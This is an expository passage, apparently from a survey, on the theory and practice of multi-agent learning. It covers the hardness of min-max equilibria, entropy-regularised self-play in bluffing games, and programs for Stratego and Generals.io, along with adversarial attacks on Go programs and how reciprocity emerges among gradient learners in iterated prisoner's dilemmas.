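So far the learners have had trouble with particular games. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) examines whether any method can reliably find even a weak local equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

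A local equilibrium here is a point where neither player can improve its result by more than ε with a move of length at most δ. Such a point always exists if δ is below √(2ε/L), where L is the payoff's smoothness constant. In the game with payoff (x₁ − x₂)², L is 4, so if ε is 0.01, this guarantee covers only moves shorter than about 0.07. When x₁ = x₂, player 1 earns nothing and can gain at most 0.005 from a move that short, so every such point counts as an equilibrium. If δ is about as large as the whole range of choices, there may be no equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

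The existence proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex region into itself keeps at least one point fixed. The map here takes one joint gradient step and projects the result back into the region if it falls outside. Some point therefore does not move, but the theorem gives no quick way to find it.

**PPAD** is a class of problems with this character. In its defining problem, one-way corridors connect 2ⁿ rooms. Each room has at most one way in and one way out, and a short program gives the neighbours of any room. The solver starts in a room with a way out but no way in, and has to find another room with only a way in or only a way out. One must exist, because the path from the first room can never return to a room it has already passed through, so it must eventually end. Following the path will therefore find a solution, but the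 walk could be extremely long, since n = 100 gives about 10³⁰ rooms.

PPAD is the class of problems that can be efficiently translated into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be efficiently translated into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD itself. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding their weak local equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so no efficient method exists unless every problem in PPAD has one. They also prove that any method that learns about the game only by querying values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, 1/ε, the smoothness constant and the steepness of the function. This second result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. With a single loss, polynomially many queries are enough.

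The difference arises because the current value of a single loss limits how many improving moves can remain, whereas the value of a zero-sum game does not. Every improving move lowers a single loss. In a zero-sum game, one player's improving move might lower the value by 1 and the other's might raise it by 1. The value can then alternate between 4 and 5 for a trillion moves, or the path can close into a loop, so a value of 4 doesn't show how many moves remain.

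The proof uses this to build a smooth function that contains a very long path. In a sketch from the MIT lectures, one player chooses a triangle in a coloured grid and the other chooses one of its edges. Each improving move leads one step further along a path of triangles, and the function alternates between +1 and −1 until the path ends. Querying the function at any point on the path gives information about the next turn but almost none about where the path ends.

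### Whether the players' choices must be tied together

The 2020 proof applies to games in which the players' strategies must satisfy a joint constraint, so one player's choice restricts what the other may choose. Two networks in training have no such constraint, since either can take any parameters whatever the other does. Daskalakis's slides mention the possibility of "global constraints" when describing the setting, but state the theorem simply for two-player zero-sum games.

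The proof needs this constraint. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) explains that the earlier proofs all use a function of the form F(x) · (x − y), where fixed points of a map related to F are hard to find. The gradient for x is F(x) plus an unwanted term proportional to x − y. If the constraint keeps x close to y, that term is negligible and any local equilibrium solves the hard fixed-point problem. Without the constraint, x and y can move apart, and a local equilibrium may not solve it. The function is also linear in y, and efficient methods exist for such games when the players choose independently.

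*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* clarified the role of the constraints in 2024. Its simpler proof shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear functions, which include xy, if the two players face different constraints.

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even without the joint constraint, when each parameter can vary freely between 0 and 1. Many hardness proofs for other games reward one player for imitating the other, but in a zero-sum game this also rewards the other player for moving away. Their proof uses that conflict to encode logical circuits. Each part of the circuit has variables from both players, and a large distance between them represents 1 while a small distance represents 0. A local equilibrium must either compute the circuit correctly or leave some variables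 close together that should be far apart. Either outcome solves a PPAD-hard problem.

Several stronger results followed within months:

- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that the number of value and gradient queries must grow exponentially with the dimension, even at moderate accuracy. This holds without any unproven assumption and even for a method with unlimited computing time between queries.
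- In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that quadratic functions are enough for PPAD-hardness, even if each variable appears in at most three terms.
- *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about quadratics from games between teams. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with only two players on each side.

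Most recently, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) show in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is hard for a smaller class, CLS, even in the smallest case, where each player chooses a single number. Their lower bound on queries grows only as 1/√ε, so making the required accuracy ε a hundred times finer raises the bound tenfold. Finding a point where gradient descent stops on a single loss is also complete for CLS, so the result doesn't show that games in which each player chooses one number are harder than ordinary minimisation.

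A worst-case proof from May 2026 establishes premise 3's contrast between one loss and several for independent players with many parameters.

### What hardness implies for training

A worst-case proof is weak evidence about typical games. The functions in these proofs encode logical circuits or hidden paths, and nobody has shown that poker or a market has a similar structure. Finding a global minimum of an arbitrary smooth loss is also intractable in the worst case, yet ordinary networks trained on one loss routinely reach low values. The networks that Condorelli and Furlan trained on random games came close to Nash equilibria, although finding such equilibria is PPAD-complete in general.

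When training minimises a single loss, developers rely on experience only as evidence that the result will be good, but in a game they also rely on it as evidence that training will converge at all.

The theorems also apply to every method, so they only weakly support a claim about standard training in particular. Daskalakis and three colleagues have designed a method, Stay On the Ridge, that is guaranteed to converge to a local equilibrium. It uses second derivatives as well as gradients, and it must take exponentially long in some games.

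Another reply is that a local Nash equilibrium may be the wrong target. GANs can produce good images at stable points where the generator is not at a local minimum of its own loss. The example with x² + 2xy + y²/2 shows how such a point can be stable. If the generator moves first and the discriminator responds, the natural goal is a local minimax point. A developer who wants good images doesn't need a generator that cannot improve against a fixed discriminator. This reply is weaker for poker programs, because their developers do care about exploitability.

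A third response is to settle for a weaker kind of equilibrium. In *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) study distributions over the players' joint strategies. Given a set Φ of ways to modify a strategy, a distribution is a Φ-equilibrium if no player would gain on average by applying one of these modifications to its own strategies. If Φ contains every switch to one fixed strategy, a Φ-equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

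Cai and colleagues prove that an efficient uncoupled learning rule approximates a Φ-equilibrium whenever Φ is finite. For some infinite sets of small modifications, online gradient descent, a standard training method, is enough. These results hold even when payoffs have the irregular shapes typical of neural networks.

The simplest case shows why gradient descent succeeds. Daskalakis's slides define a local coarse correlated equilibrium as a distribution under which each player's average gradient is close to zero. Take the record of a training run as the distribution. A player's total movement equals the step size times the sum of its gradients, as long as its parameters stay inside their limits. Its average gradient is therefore

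(final parameters − initial parameters) / (step size × number of steps)

A run can circle forever and still satisfy the definition of a local equilibrium, because each player's average gradient can be small. If a player ends within a distance of 2 of where it started, its average gradient over 10,000 steps of size 0.1 is at most 0.002.

A local equilibrium guarantees only that a player would gain almost nothing, to first order, by shifting every strategy in the record by the same small amount. Larger changes, or different changes at different times, may still raise the player's payoff substantially. In the game with payoff (x₁ − x₂)², a record in which both players always choose 1 meets the condition exactly, even though player 1 earns 0 and could earn 4.

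## Bluffing and randomising learned by self-play

Poker tests whether self-play can make an agent hard to exploit, because a good player must sometimes bluff by betting with a bad hand. A game with one decision per player is enough to show why bluffing is necessary and why plain gradient learning has trouble with it.

### A small bluffing game

Two players, a bettor and a caller, each put one chip in the pot. The bettor privately draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. The bettor can then check, which ends the hand, or bet another chip. After a bet, the caller either folds and gives up the pot, or adds a chip to see the card. Unless the caller folds, the bettor wins the pot with a high card and loses it with a low one. The table gives the bettor's profit in chips.

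| | Caller calls | Caller folds |
|---|---|---|
| **Bets with a high card** | 2 | 1 |
| **Bets with a low card (bluffs)** | −2 | 1 |
| **Checks with a low card** | −1 | −1 |

Betting with a high card is never worse than checking, so suppose the bettor always does it. If the bettor bluffs with probability b and the caller calls with probability c, the bettor's average profit per hand is (c + 2b − 3bc)/2.

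A bettor who never bluffs earns nothing against a caller who always folds, and one who always bluffs earns nothing against a caller who always calls. The bettor does best by bluffing with one third of its low cards, which makes one bet in four a bluff. The caller then loses an average of one chip per bet whether it calls or folds, so the bettor earns a third of a chip per hand against any caller. If the caller calls two thirds of the time, the bettor loses an average of one chip on a low card whether it bluffs or checks. These two frequencies are the game's only Nash equilibrium.

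The gradient of the bettor's payoff with respect to b is (2 − 3c)/2, and the gradient of the caller's payoff with respect to c is (3b − 1)/2. Each depends only on the other player's probability, as in matching pennies, so gradient learners circle the equilibrium at b = 1/3 and c = 2/3 without settling there. Too much folding encourages bluffing, which leads to more calls and then to less bluffing.

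Suppose the bettor starts by bluffing 43% of the time and the caller starts at its equilibrium rate. With a step size of 0.1, both rates swing more and more widely until the caller calls every bet, after about 130 steps. From then on, the bluffing rate swings between 0 and about 75%, and the calling rate between about 30% and 100%. Stopping training at the wrong moment would therefore produce a bettor that never bluffs.

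*In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, an MIT Alumni account of recent work, describes a long-held assumption that algorithms grounded in game theory would clearly outperform general-purpose policy-gradient methods in games with hidden information.

### How regularisation damps the cycle

In self-play, the extra term that regularisation adds to each agent's objective is usually an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. The entropy of the bettor's choice is

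H(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

The entropy H(b) is highest at b = 1/2. A bonus of τH(b), where the developer chooses the weight τ, adds τ ln((1 − b)/b) to the bettor's gradient. The caller gets the same bonus for its own choice.

When the caller calls too often, the bettor's payoff still pushes b down. But the entropy term pushes back harder the further b falls below one half, so b falls less than it would without the term. The caller then faces more bluffs and lowers its calling rate less. Each swing is smaller than the last, and both probabilities settle.

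With τ = 0.1 and the same step size as before, the distance from the resting point shrinks by about 3% per step in the long run. But the resting point has moved. The bettor now bluffs 38.9% of the time and the caller calls 69.7% of the time, which makes their strategies exploitable by about 0.028 and 0.015 of a chip per hand.

A smaller bonus reduces this bias but also weakens the damping. With τ = 0.01, each player's exploitability at the resting point is only about 0.002, but at a step size of 0.1 the players spiral away from that point. They converge only if the step size is below about 0.04. At a step size of 0.01, they take about 2,000 steps to halve their distance from the resting point. Developers therefore often start with a large bonus and reduce both the bonus and the step size during training.

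DeepNash, a program that Google DeepMind built for the board game Stratego, removes the bias differently. Physics Today describes a repeated cycle of penalising departures from a reference policy, training until the agents settle, and making the result the new reference. In the bluffing game, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and a reference policy that starts at even odds, the bluffing rate settles at 38.9%, 32.9%, 32.8% and 33.3% over four rounds, and the calling rate at 69.7%, 68.4%, 66.7% and 66.5%. The bias disappears because a policy that matches its reference incurs no penalty.

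Theory supports this well beyond games with two numbers. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* shows that certain regularised equilibria can be made arbitrarily close to Nash equilibria. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches a regularised equilibrium. The guarantee is for the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last.

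### The comparison of policy-gradient methods

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested whether the game-theoretic algorithms really are better. Earlier work had mostly measured exploitability in tiny games or compared agents by having them play one another in large ones. Head-to-head results are hard to interpret because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Rudolph and colleagues wanted to measure exploitability exactly in games large enough to need a neural network.

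The five chosen games are Liar's Dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on a three-by-three board where players cannot see each other's moves. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns raising a claim about all four dice until one challenges the other. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A player who picks an occupied cell in tic-tac-toe or Hex chooses again in the ordinary version and loses the turn in the "abrupt" version. An information state is everything a player has observed up to a decision.

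| Game | Game states (billions) | Information states (millions) | First player's equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liar's Dice** | 0.24 | 15.7 | 0.02 |
| **Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe** | 19.9 | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| **Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe** | 27.1 | 23.3 | 0.55 |
| **Dark Hex** | 19.1 | 6.1 | 1.00 |
| **Abrupt Dark Hex** | 29.3 | 27.3 | 0.38 |

Leduc Hold'em, a simplified poker game that many earlier papers used, has only 936 information states. In the board games, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The first player in ordinary Dark Hex can always win with a fixed strategy, so this game does not test randomising.

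Exploitability here is the average payoff of a best-responding opponent that plays half its games in each seat. The software computes it by describing a policy as the probability that a player makes each whole sequence of its own moves, which is about a thousand times more compact than the full game tree. This makes the expected payoff linear in each player's probabilities, as it is in b and c in the bluffing game. With one policy fixed, the software calculates the value of each of the opponent's sequences and works backwards from the last decisions, choosing the best action at every information state. The calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

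The study compared seven methods:

| Method | How it trains |
|---|---|
| **PPO, PPG, MMD** | Generic policy gradients with an entropy bonus and some limit on how far each update moves the policy |
| **R-NaD** | The regularised method behind DeepNash |
| **NFSP** | Learns best responses to an average of past policies |
| **PSRO** | Adds best responses to a growing population of policies |
| **ESCHER** | Uses neural networks to minimise regret at each information state |

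Rudolph and colleagues tested each method with 50 randomly chosen settings per game and ran every setting three times, for 10 million steps each. They then reran the five best settings for each method and game ten times from new random starts, so that lucky runs in the first round would not inflate the results. The two rounds totalled 7,000 runs.

PPO, PPG and MMD did best and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in some cases but usually had higher exploitability. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO occasionally found an equilibrium in ordinary Dark Hex, but its median setting had a final exploitability of about 0.99 or 1 in all four board games. An exploitability of 1 means that a best-responding opponent always wins. Games between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

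The winning methods were still far from equilibrium. In a check against earlier results, the researchers' version of MMD had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex after 10 million steps. If there are no draws, an opponent who gains 0.20 per game wins 60% of the time. A classical solver that stores a separate strategy for every information state reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games. Such a solver is impractical for a game as large as Stratego, so the relevant comparison there is among neural methods.

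Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one method from each of the NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER families, which have dozens of variants. They also tuned methods they expected to lose, though they published every run and setting. Longer training might change the ranking, because exploitability seemed to keep falling after 10 million steps. The result is strong evidence that generic policy gradients can compete with these methods, but weaker evidence that they are better in general.

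### Whether regularised self-play is still standard

An entropy bonus depends only on the agent's own policy, so an agent trained with one still treats its opponent as a constant. Developers also use the bonus to encourage exploration when training a single agent. Regularised self-play is therefore standard training if the bonus counts as part of the loss.

A stricter reading would allow only the game's own payoff. There is also the practical objection that results depend heavily on the amount of regularisation. The best average results came from entropy weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while the default settings in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that this gap may explain why policy gradients performed so badly in earlier comparisons.

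The two readings lead to different verdicts on Daskalakis's first caveat. Unregularised gradient play fails in the way premise 3 predicts, at least in games that require randomising. But the remedy is to raise a setting that most training code already contains. Daskalakis could reasonably reply that knowing to raise it, and measuring exploitability to see whether it helped, both take some game theory. Even so, game theory plays a much smaller role here than in Libratus.

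### Larger games

Self-play had produced elaborate behaviour before these comparisons. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) describes training a population of agents together in simulated football. The agents progressed from random movement to chasing the ball and then to signs of teamwork. Both experiments showed that competing learners can push one another towards new tactics, but neither established that the final policies were hard to exploit.

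Stratego is a harder test of hidden information. Each player has 40 pieces whose identities the opponent cannot see, so bluffing about which pieces are strong is a large part of the game. DeepNash learned the game through regularised self-play and does not search ahead when choosing moves. According to Google DeepMind (2022), it reached the top three among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform.

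A newer program, Ataraxos, is much stronger. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes its level as vastly superhuman, and *Nature* published the work in October 2026. The research team includes Farina, who taught the MIT course with Daskalakis and co-wrote the policy-gradient comparison. In July 2025, Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports that it also won 39 of 41 games against leading players at the world championship.

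Training Ataraxos took one week on 16 graphics processors, plus four days on four more for a second network, and cost less than $8,000. It played 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). The researchers pushed it to keep varying its setups and moves, because opponents can exploit a predictable player. They used a single regularised learner rather than a population, and averaged its parameters during training. During a match, the second network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program searches ahead from plausible arrangements before it moves. Because the program combines learning with search, its match results can't show how well the learned policy would have done alone.

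A program for the online strategy game Generals.io comes closer to testing the learning algorithm alone. Two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's general. Each sees only the area around their own territory, so feints and hidden attacks are valuable. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network with PPO and an entropy bonus. It played only against its current self, and its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They used no human games, search or population of opponents. Early in training, the two generals started close together because a random player would almost never find a distant one.

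After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month deployment and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. Averaging parameters does not generally give the average strategy, but here it improved play. From the 4,000th update onwards, the averaged network was rated on average 65 points higher than the latest one, which corresponds to winning about 59% of the games between them. They suggest that the average preserves responses to opponents that the latest network no longer meets.

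One of the network's attention heads also appears to track the hidden location of the enemy general. After the two armies had met but before the program had seen the general, this head focused most strongly on the general's true area in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess among 64 areas. This is some evidence that self-play can produce the beliefs about other players that behavioural game theorists require of a strategic agent, even without a direct reward for them. It does not prove that the policy uses the information.

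Obscuro is a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) attribute its strength to advances in search, so its success is little evidence about what standard training can produce.

### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

A winning record against people shows that an agent is strong, but a well-prepared opponent may still be able to exploit it. In the bluffing game, a bettor who never bluffs earns half a chip per hand from a caller who always calls, while the equilibrium strategy earns a third of a chip. However, a caller who notices that the bettor never bluffs can reduce the bettor's profit to zero.

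KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned largely through self-play combined with search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained attackers specifically to beat it. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering it into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well by normal standards. The best-known attack leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then fail to recognise that the ring is in danger of capture.

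The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness was probably not specific to one training run. Human experts could learn the attack and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers then included such attacks in its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

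- training on hand-built positions that contain the attack;
- repeated rounds in which new attackers and defenders train against each other;
- a different network architecture.

Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks belonged to the same class as the original.

Rotation around a mixed equilibrium cannot explain this failure, because both players in Go see the whole board and an optimal strategy does not need to randomise. A more likely explanation is that self-play produces the positions strong players reach, while the attackers lead the game into unusual positions where the network has learned little. More regularisation might broaden the range of positions in training, but the Go results give no reason to expect it to cover them all. Search did not protect KataGo either, which matters for Ataraxos, whose strength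 also depends partly on search.

Niemeijer's match against Ataraxos lasted three weeks, so he had time between games to look for weaknesses. This is better evidence than a single afternoon's play, but a person studying 20 games is a much weaker attacker than a program that can train repeatedly against a fixed opponent. The results in Generals.io have the same limitation. Rudolph and colleagues note that low exploitability tends to bring wins against ordinary opponents, but the Go attacks show that such wins do not imply low exploitability.

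### Why two-player zero-sum games are the favourable case

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game against any opponent, including one that plays badly or uses a strategy from a different equilibrium. Each player can therefore learn a good strategy without coordinating with the other. Minimising exploitability is also a sensible goal, because whatever one player loses the other gains.

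Neither advantage carries over to games in general. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and want their choices to match. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right, but if one driver follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they crash. With three players, a strategy that is safe when either opponent alone changes behaviour may fail when both change at once.

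The Stratego researchers adapted their method to two games beyond this case, according to RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej*. In Hanabi, a card game, all players share a score, and in Dou dizhu, two players team up against a third. The rules of both games set the sides, so an agent never has to decide whether to cooperate with a potential rival. Straka and colleagues' software also supports team games and free-for-alls, but they trained agents only for two-player games.

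An entropy bonus does not solve a social dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1, agents trained with an entropy weight of 0.1 would end up cooperating in about one game in 22,000. The bonus stops gradient learners from circling, but circling is not the problem in this game, because the learners move directly toward mutual defection.

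## Reciprocity between gradient learners in repeated social dilemmas

Gradient learners end up defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can reciprocate by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, but agents that only follow their own gradients may not learn to do so.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma played for many rounds. In a common version, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b, while a player who defects loses and gives nothing. If b = 1 and c = 0.5, two cooperators earn 0.5 each per round and two defectors earn 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 1, and the cooperator loses 0.5.

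Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so a player who defects against it once saves c now but misses out on b in the next round, if there is one. If each round leads to another with probability δ, defecting brings no gain as long as δb is at least c. With the payoffs above, δ must be at least 1/2 for this to hold. Both players using tit-for-tat is then a Nash equilibrium. Both always defecting is also an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates with someone who never does loses c and gets nothing back.

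The game has many other equilibria. According to the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, almost any payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee alone can occur in an equilibrium if the game is long enough. For example, two players could cooperate only in every other round, earning an average of 0.25, with each threatening to defect forever if the other breaks the pattern. Equilibrium theory therefore can't predict what learners will do in this game.

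Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until someone makes another mistake, and over a long game each cooperates in only half the rounds. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes cooperating after the other player defects.

### When cooperating pays

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies gradient learners whose strategies consist of two probabilities. An agent cooperates with probability p if the other agent cooperated in the last round, and with probability q if the other defected. Tit-for-tat is (p, q) = (1, 0), always defecting is (0, 0) and always cooperating is (1, 1). The difference r = p − q measures how strongly an agent reciprocates.

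Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which agents 1 and 2 cooperate over a very long game. Agent 2 cooperates at rate q₂ after defections and at a rate r₂ higher after cooperation, so

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

Agent 1's average payoff per round is therefore

b·x₂ − c·x₁ = b·q₂ + (b·r₂ − c)·x₁

Agent 1 controls only x₁, which rises if the agent raises either of its two probabilities. Both parts of its gradient therefore have the same sign as b·r₂ − c. Cooperating more raises agent 1's own payoff only if agent 2's reciprocity is greater than c/b.

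The table shows this for two opponents when b = 1 and c = 0.5.

| Opponent's (p, q) | r | b·r − c | Payoff for always cooperating | Payoff for always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The opponents at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) would both cooperate half the time with a player who tossed a coin each round, but a gradient learner becomes less cooperative against the first and more cooperative against the second. A learner comes to defect against an opponent who always cooperates, because that opponent's r is zero.

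With many opponents, the learner follows an average of these gradients. Suppose some opponents play (0.9, 0.1) and the rest always defect. An agent that treats all opponents alike gains by cooperating more only if the average r is above 0.5, which requires more than 62.5% of them to be reciprocators. An agent that already reciprocates needs fewer reciprocators, because raising p makes it cooperate more only with opponents that have just cooperated.

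Reciprocity therefore benefits an agent only once it is fairly common in the population. If agents start with p and q drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average r is zero and only one agent in eight has an r above 0.5. Wolfe and Plotkin calculate that, with these payoffs, the gradient in such a population points towards less cooperation at every possible strategy.

### Populations that learn at different speeds

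Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents starting from random strategies. At each step, every agent computed the exact gradient of its average payoff against the whole population, and all of them updated at once. The researchers kept p and q between 0.001 and 0.999, so every agent occasionally made a mistake. No agent anticipated how the others would learn, so this is standard training.

When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When the learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population ended up close to generous tit-for-tat. The agents then nearly always reciprocated cooperation and forgave about half of all defections. Their payoffs were close to 0.5 per round, the most that all of them could earn together.

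The two populations went through similar stages before they diverged:

- **Forgiveness collapses.** The fast learners quickly lower both p and q. Slow learners have barely moved by the time defection is common.
- **Nobody forgives.** Every agent reaches the lowest possible q, and only p still changes.
- **The population splits from the other case.** If enough agents have a high p, the rest become reciprocal too, and then more forgiving. Otherwise everyone's p falls until they all defect.

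Slow learners matter because they lose their forgiveness when most other agents are already defecting. An agent uses p only after its opponent has cooperated, so against a population that nearly always defects, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that started with a high p can therefore reach the second stage with p almost intact.

The few most reciprocal agents matter more than the population's average reciprocity. When forgiveness had collapsed, the population with equal learning rates had the higher average p, but its highest values of p were lower. Two strongly reciprocal agents have a large effect on each other's gradients because one extra act of cooperation leads to a long run of mutual cooperation.

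Wolfe and Plotkin tested whether the outcome was already settled by this stage. The varied population still reached generous tit-for-tat when they gave it equal, low learning rates from then on, and the other population still ended in defection when they gave it varied rates.

They also proved a condition for each outcome when q stays at its minimum, so that nobody forgives. Everyone moves to tit-for-tat if the average of (b·r − c)(1 + r) over all agents is positive. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, a population of only tit-for-tat players and defectors meets this condition if more than a third play tit-for-tat. The condition that guarantees defection is stricter because it gives much more weight to the most reciprocal agents.

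Neither simulated population met the condition for defection or the condition for tit-for-tat just after its forgiveness collapsed. The population with equal rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900. The population with varied rates began to forgive again before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, so the theorem does not cover its recovery, and the evidence for that recovery comes from simulation.

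Another theorem explains why the varied population stops at generous tit-for-tat. If every agent has the highest possible p, the only distribution in which no agent gains by changing q is the one where every agent has r = c/b. Then b·r − c is zero, so an opponent earns the same whatever it does. A player who always defects against generous tit-for-tat earns about 0.5 per round, the same as a cooperator would, while the generous player loses about 0.25.

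This makes the equilibrium fragile. If every agent becomes slightly more forgiving, r falls below c/b and all their gradients point towards defection. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with equal, sufficiently small learning rates never recovers from such a shift. In 500 simulations with random disturbances to some of the agents, populations always returned to high reciprocity when their learning rates varied and never did when the rates were equal.

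Cooperation was also more common when b was larger relative to c, and some b/c ratios were too low for any spread of learning rates to help. With 10 agents, chance often determined the outcome, but with 1,000 the outcome was nearly certain one way or the other.

The model is much simpler than most multi-agent training. Its agents have two parameters, remember one round, and have access to their exact gradients against everyone. Strategies that also depend on an agent's own last move could change the result, for instance by allowing extortion. Wolfe and Plotkin say they do not know what would happen if each agent met only a sample of the others.

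### Random partners and noise

An earlier model suggests that meeting only a few opponents at a time can help. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 gradient learners who met in pairs. Each pair played a repeated prisoner's dilemma averaging 10,000 rounds, and then each player took one small gradient step against that partner. Each player's strategy depended on both players' moves in the previous round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points per round, and mutual defection earned each 1.

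When the pairs were permanent, the average payoff fell close to 1. When the researchers drew new pairs at random before each step, the average first fell and then rose to 3, so the whole population learned to cooperate. All the agents had the same learning rate.

The agents follow a path similar to that of Wolfe and Plotkin's varied population. Most first drift towards defection, but a few remain close to tit-for-tat. Once nearly everyone defects, these few gain by being more cooperative and more forgiving, and their partners gain by cooperating with them.

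Random partners also helped when McAvoy and colleagues replaced the gradient with trial and error, where an agent tries a nearby strategy and keeps it if it earns more. In another version of the dilemma, two players do best by taking turns defecting. Large mixed populations learned to do this, while permanent pairs mostly ended up defecting.

In a game where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, permanent pairs did better than agents with changing partners because they could settle into different roles more easily. The starting strategies also matter. If every agent always defects at the start, no amount of mixing partners produces cooperation. Two agents that start out always cooperating learn to defect, whereas two that start with tit-for-tat keep cooperating, even though both pairs cooperate fully at first.

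McAvoy's agents learned to cooperate even with equal learning rates, unlike Wolfe and Plotkin's. This is probably because of noise. When each agent responds to one random partner at a time, two agents with the same strategy can get different updates, which preserves variety. Wolfe and Plotkin found that small random changes to each update also led populations with equal learning rates to something close to generous tit-for-tat.

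Noise did not prevent cooperation from collapsing in most isolated pairs. Of 1,000 pairs of noisy learners, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation, and the other 1.1% stayed near full cooperation. Those few pairs may have been reciprocal from the start, since both learners begin with an r above 0.5 in about one in 64 randomly chosen pairs.

Other kinds of noise can make cooperation harder. In simulations from *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023), players cooperated less when they updated their strategies from a limited memory of payoffs than when they used exact expected payoffs. Randomness in whom an agent meets may therefore help cooperation while noise in its payoff estimates hinders it, and a typical policy-gradient learner has both.

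### Networks and partner selection

Agents often meet only some of the population, and may choose whom they meet. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) studied this with 32 agents. Each trained its own neural network on its own rewards using deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. Each agent saw its opponent's last move before choosing its own. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost.

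The agents cooperated more in sparse networks, where each had few neighbours and the paths between agents were long. In one type of network, the share of interactions ending in mutual defection never rose above 60% when the average path was longer than three links, but it often exceeded 80% when the average path was shorter than 2.5. Most of the denser random networks ended in complete mutual defection.

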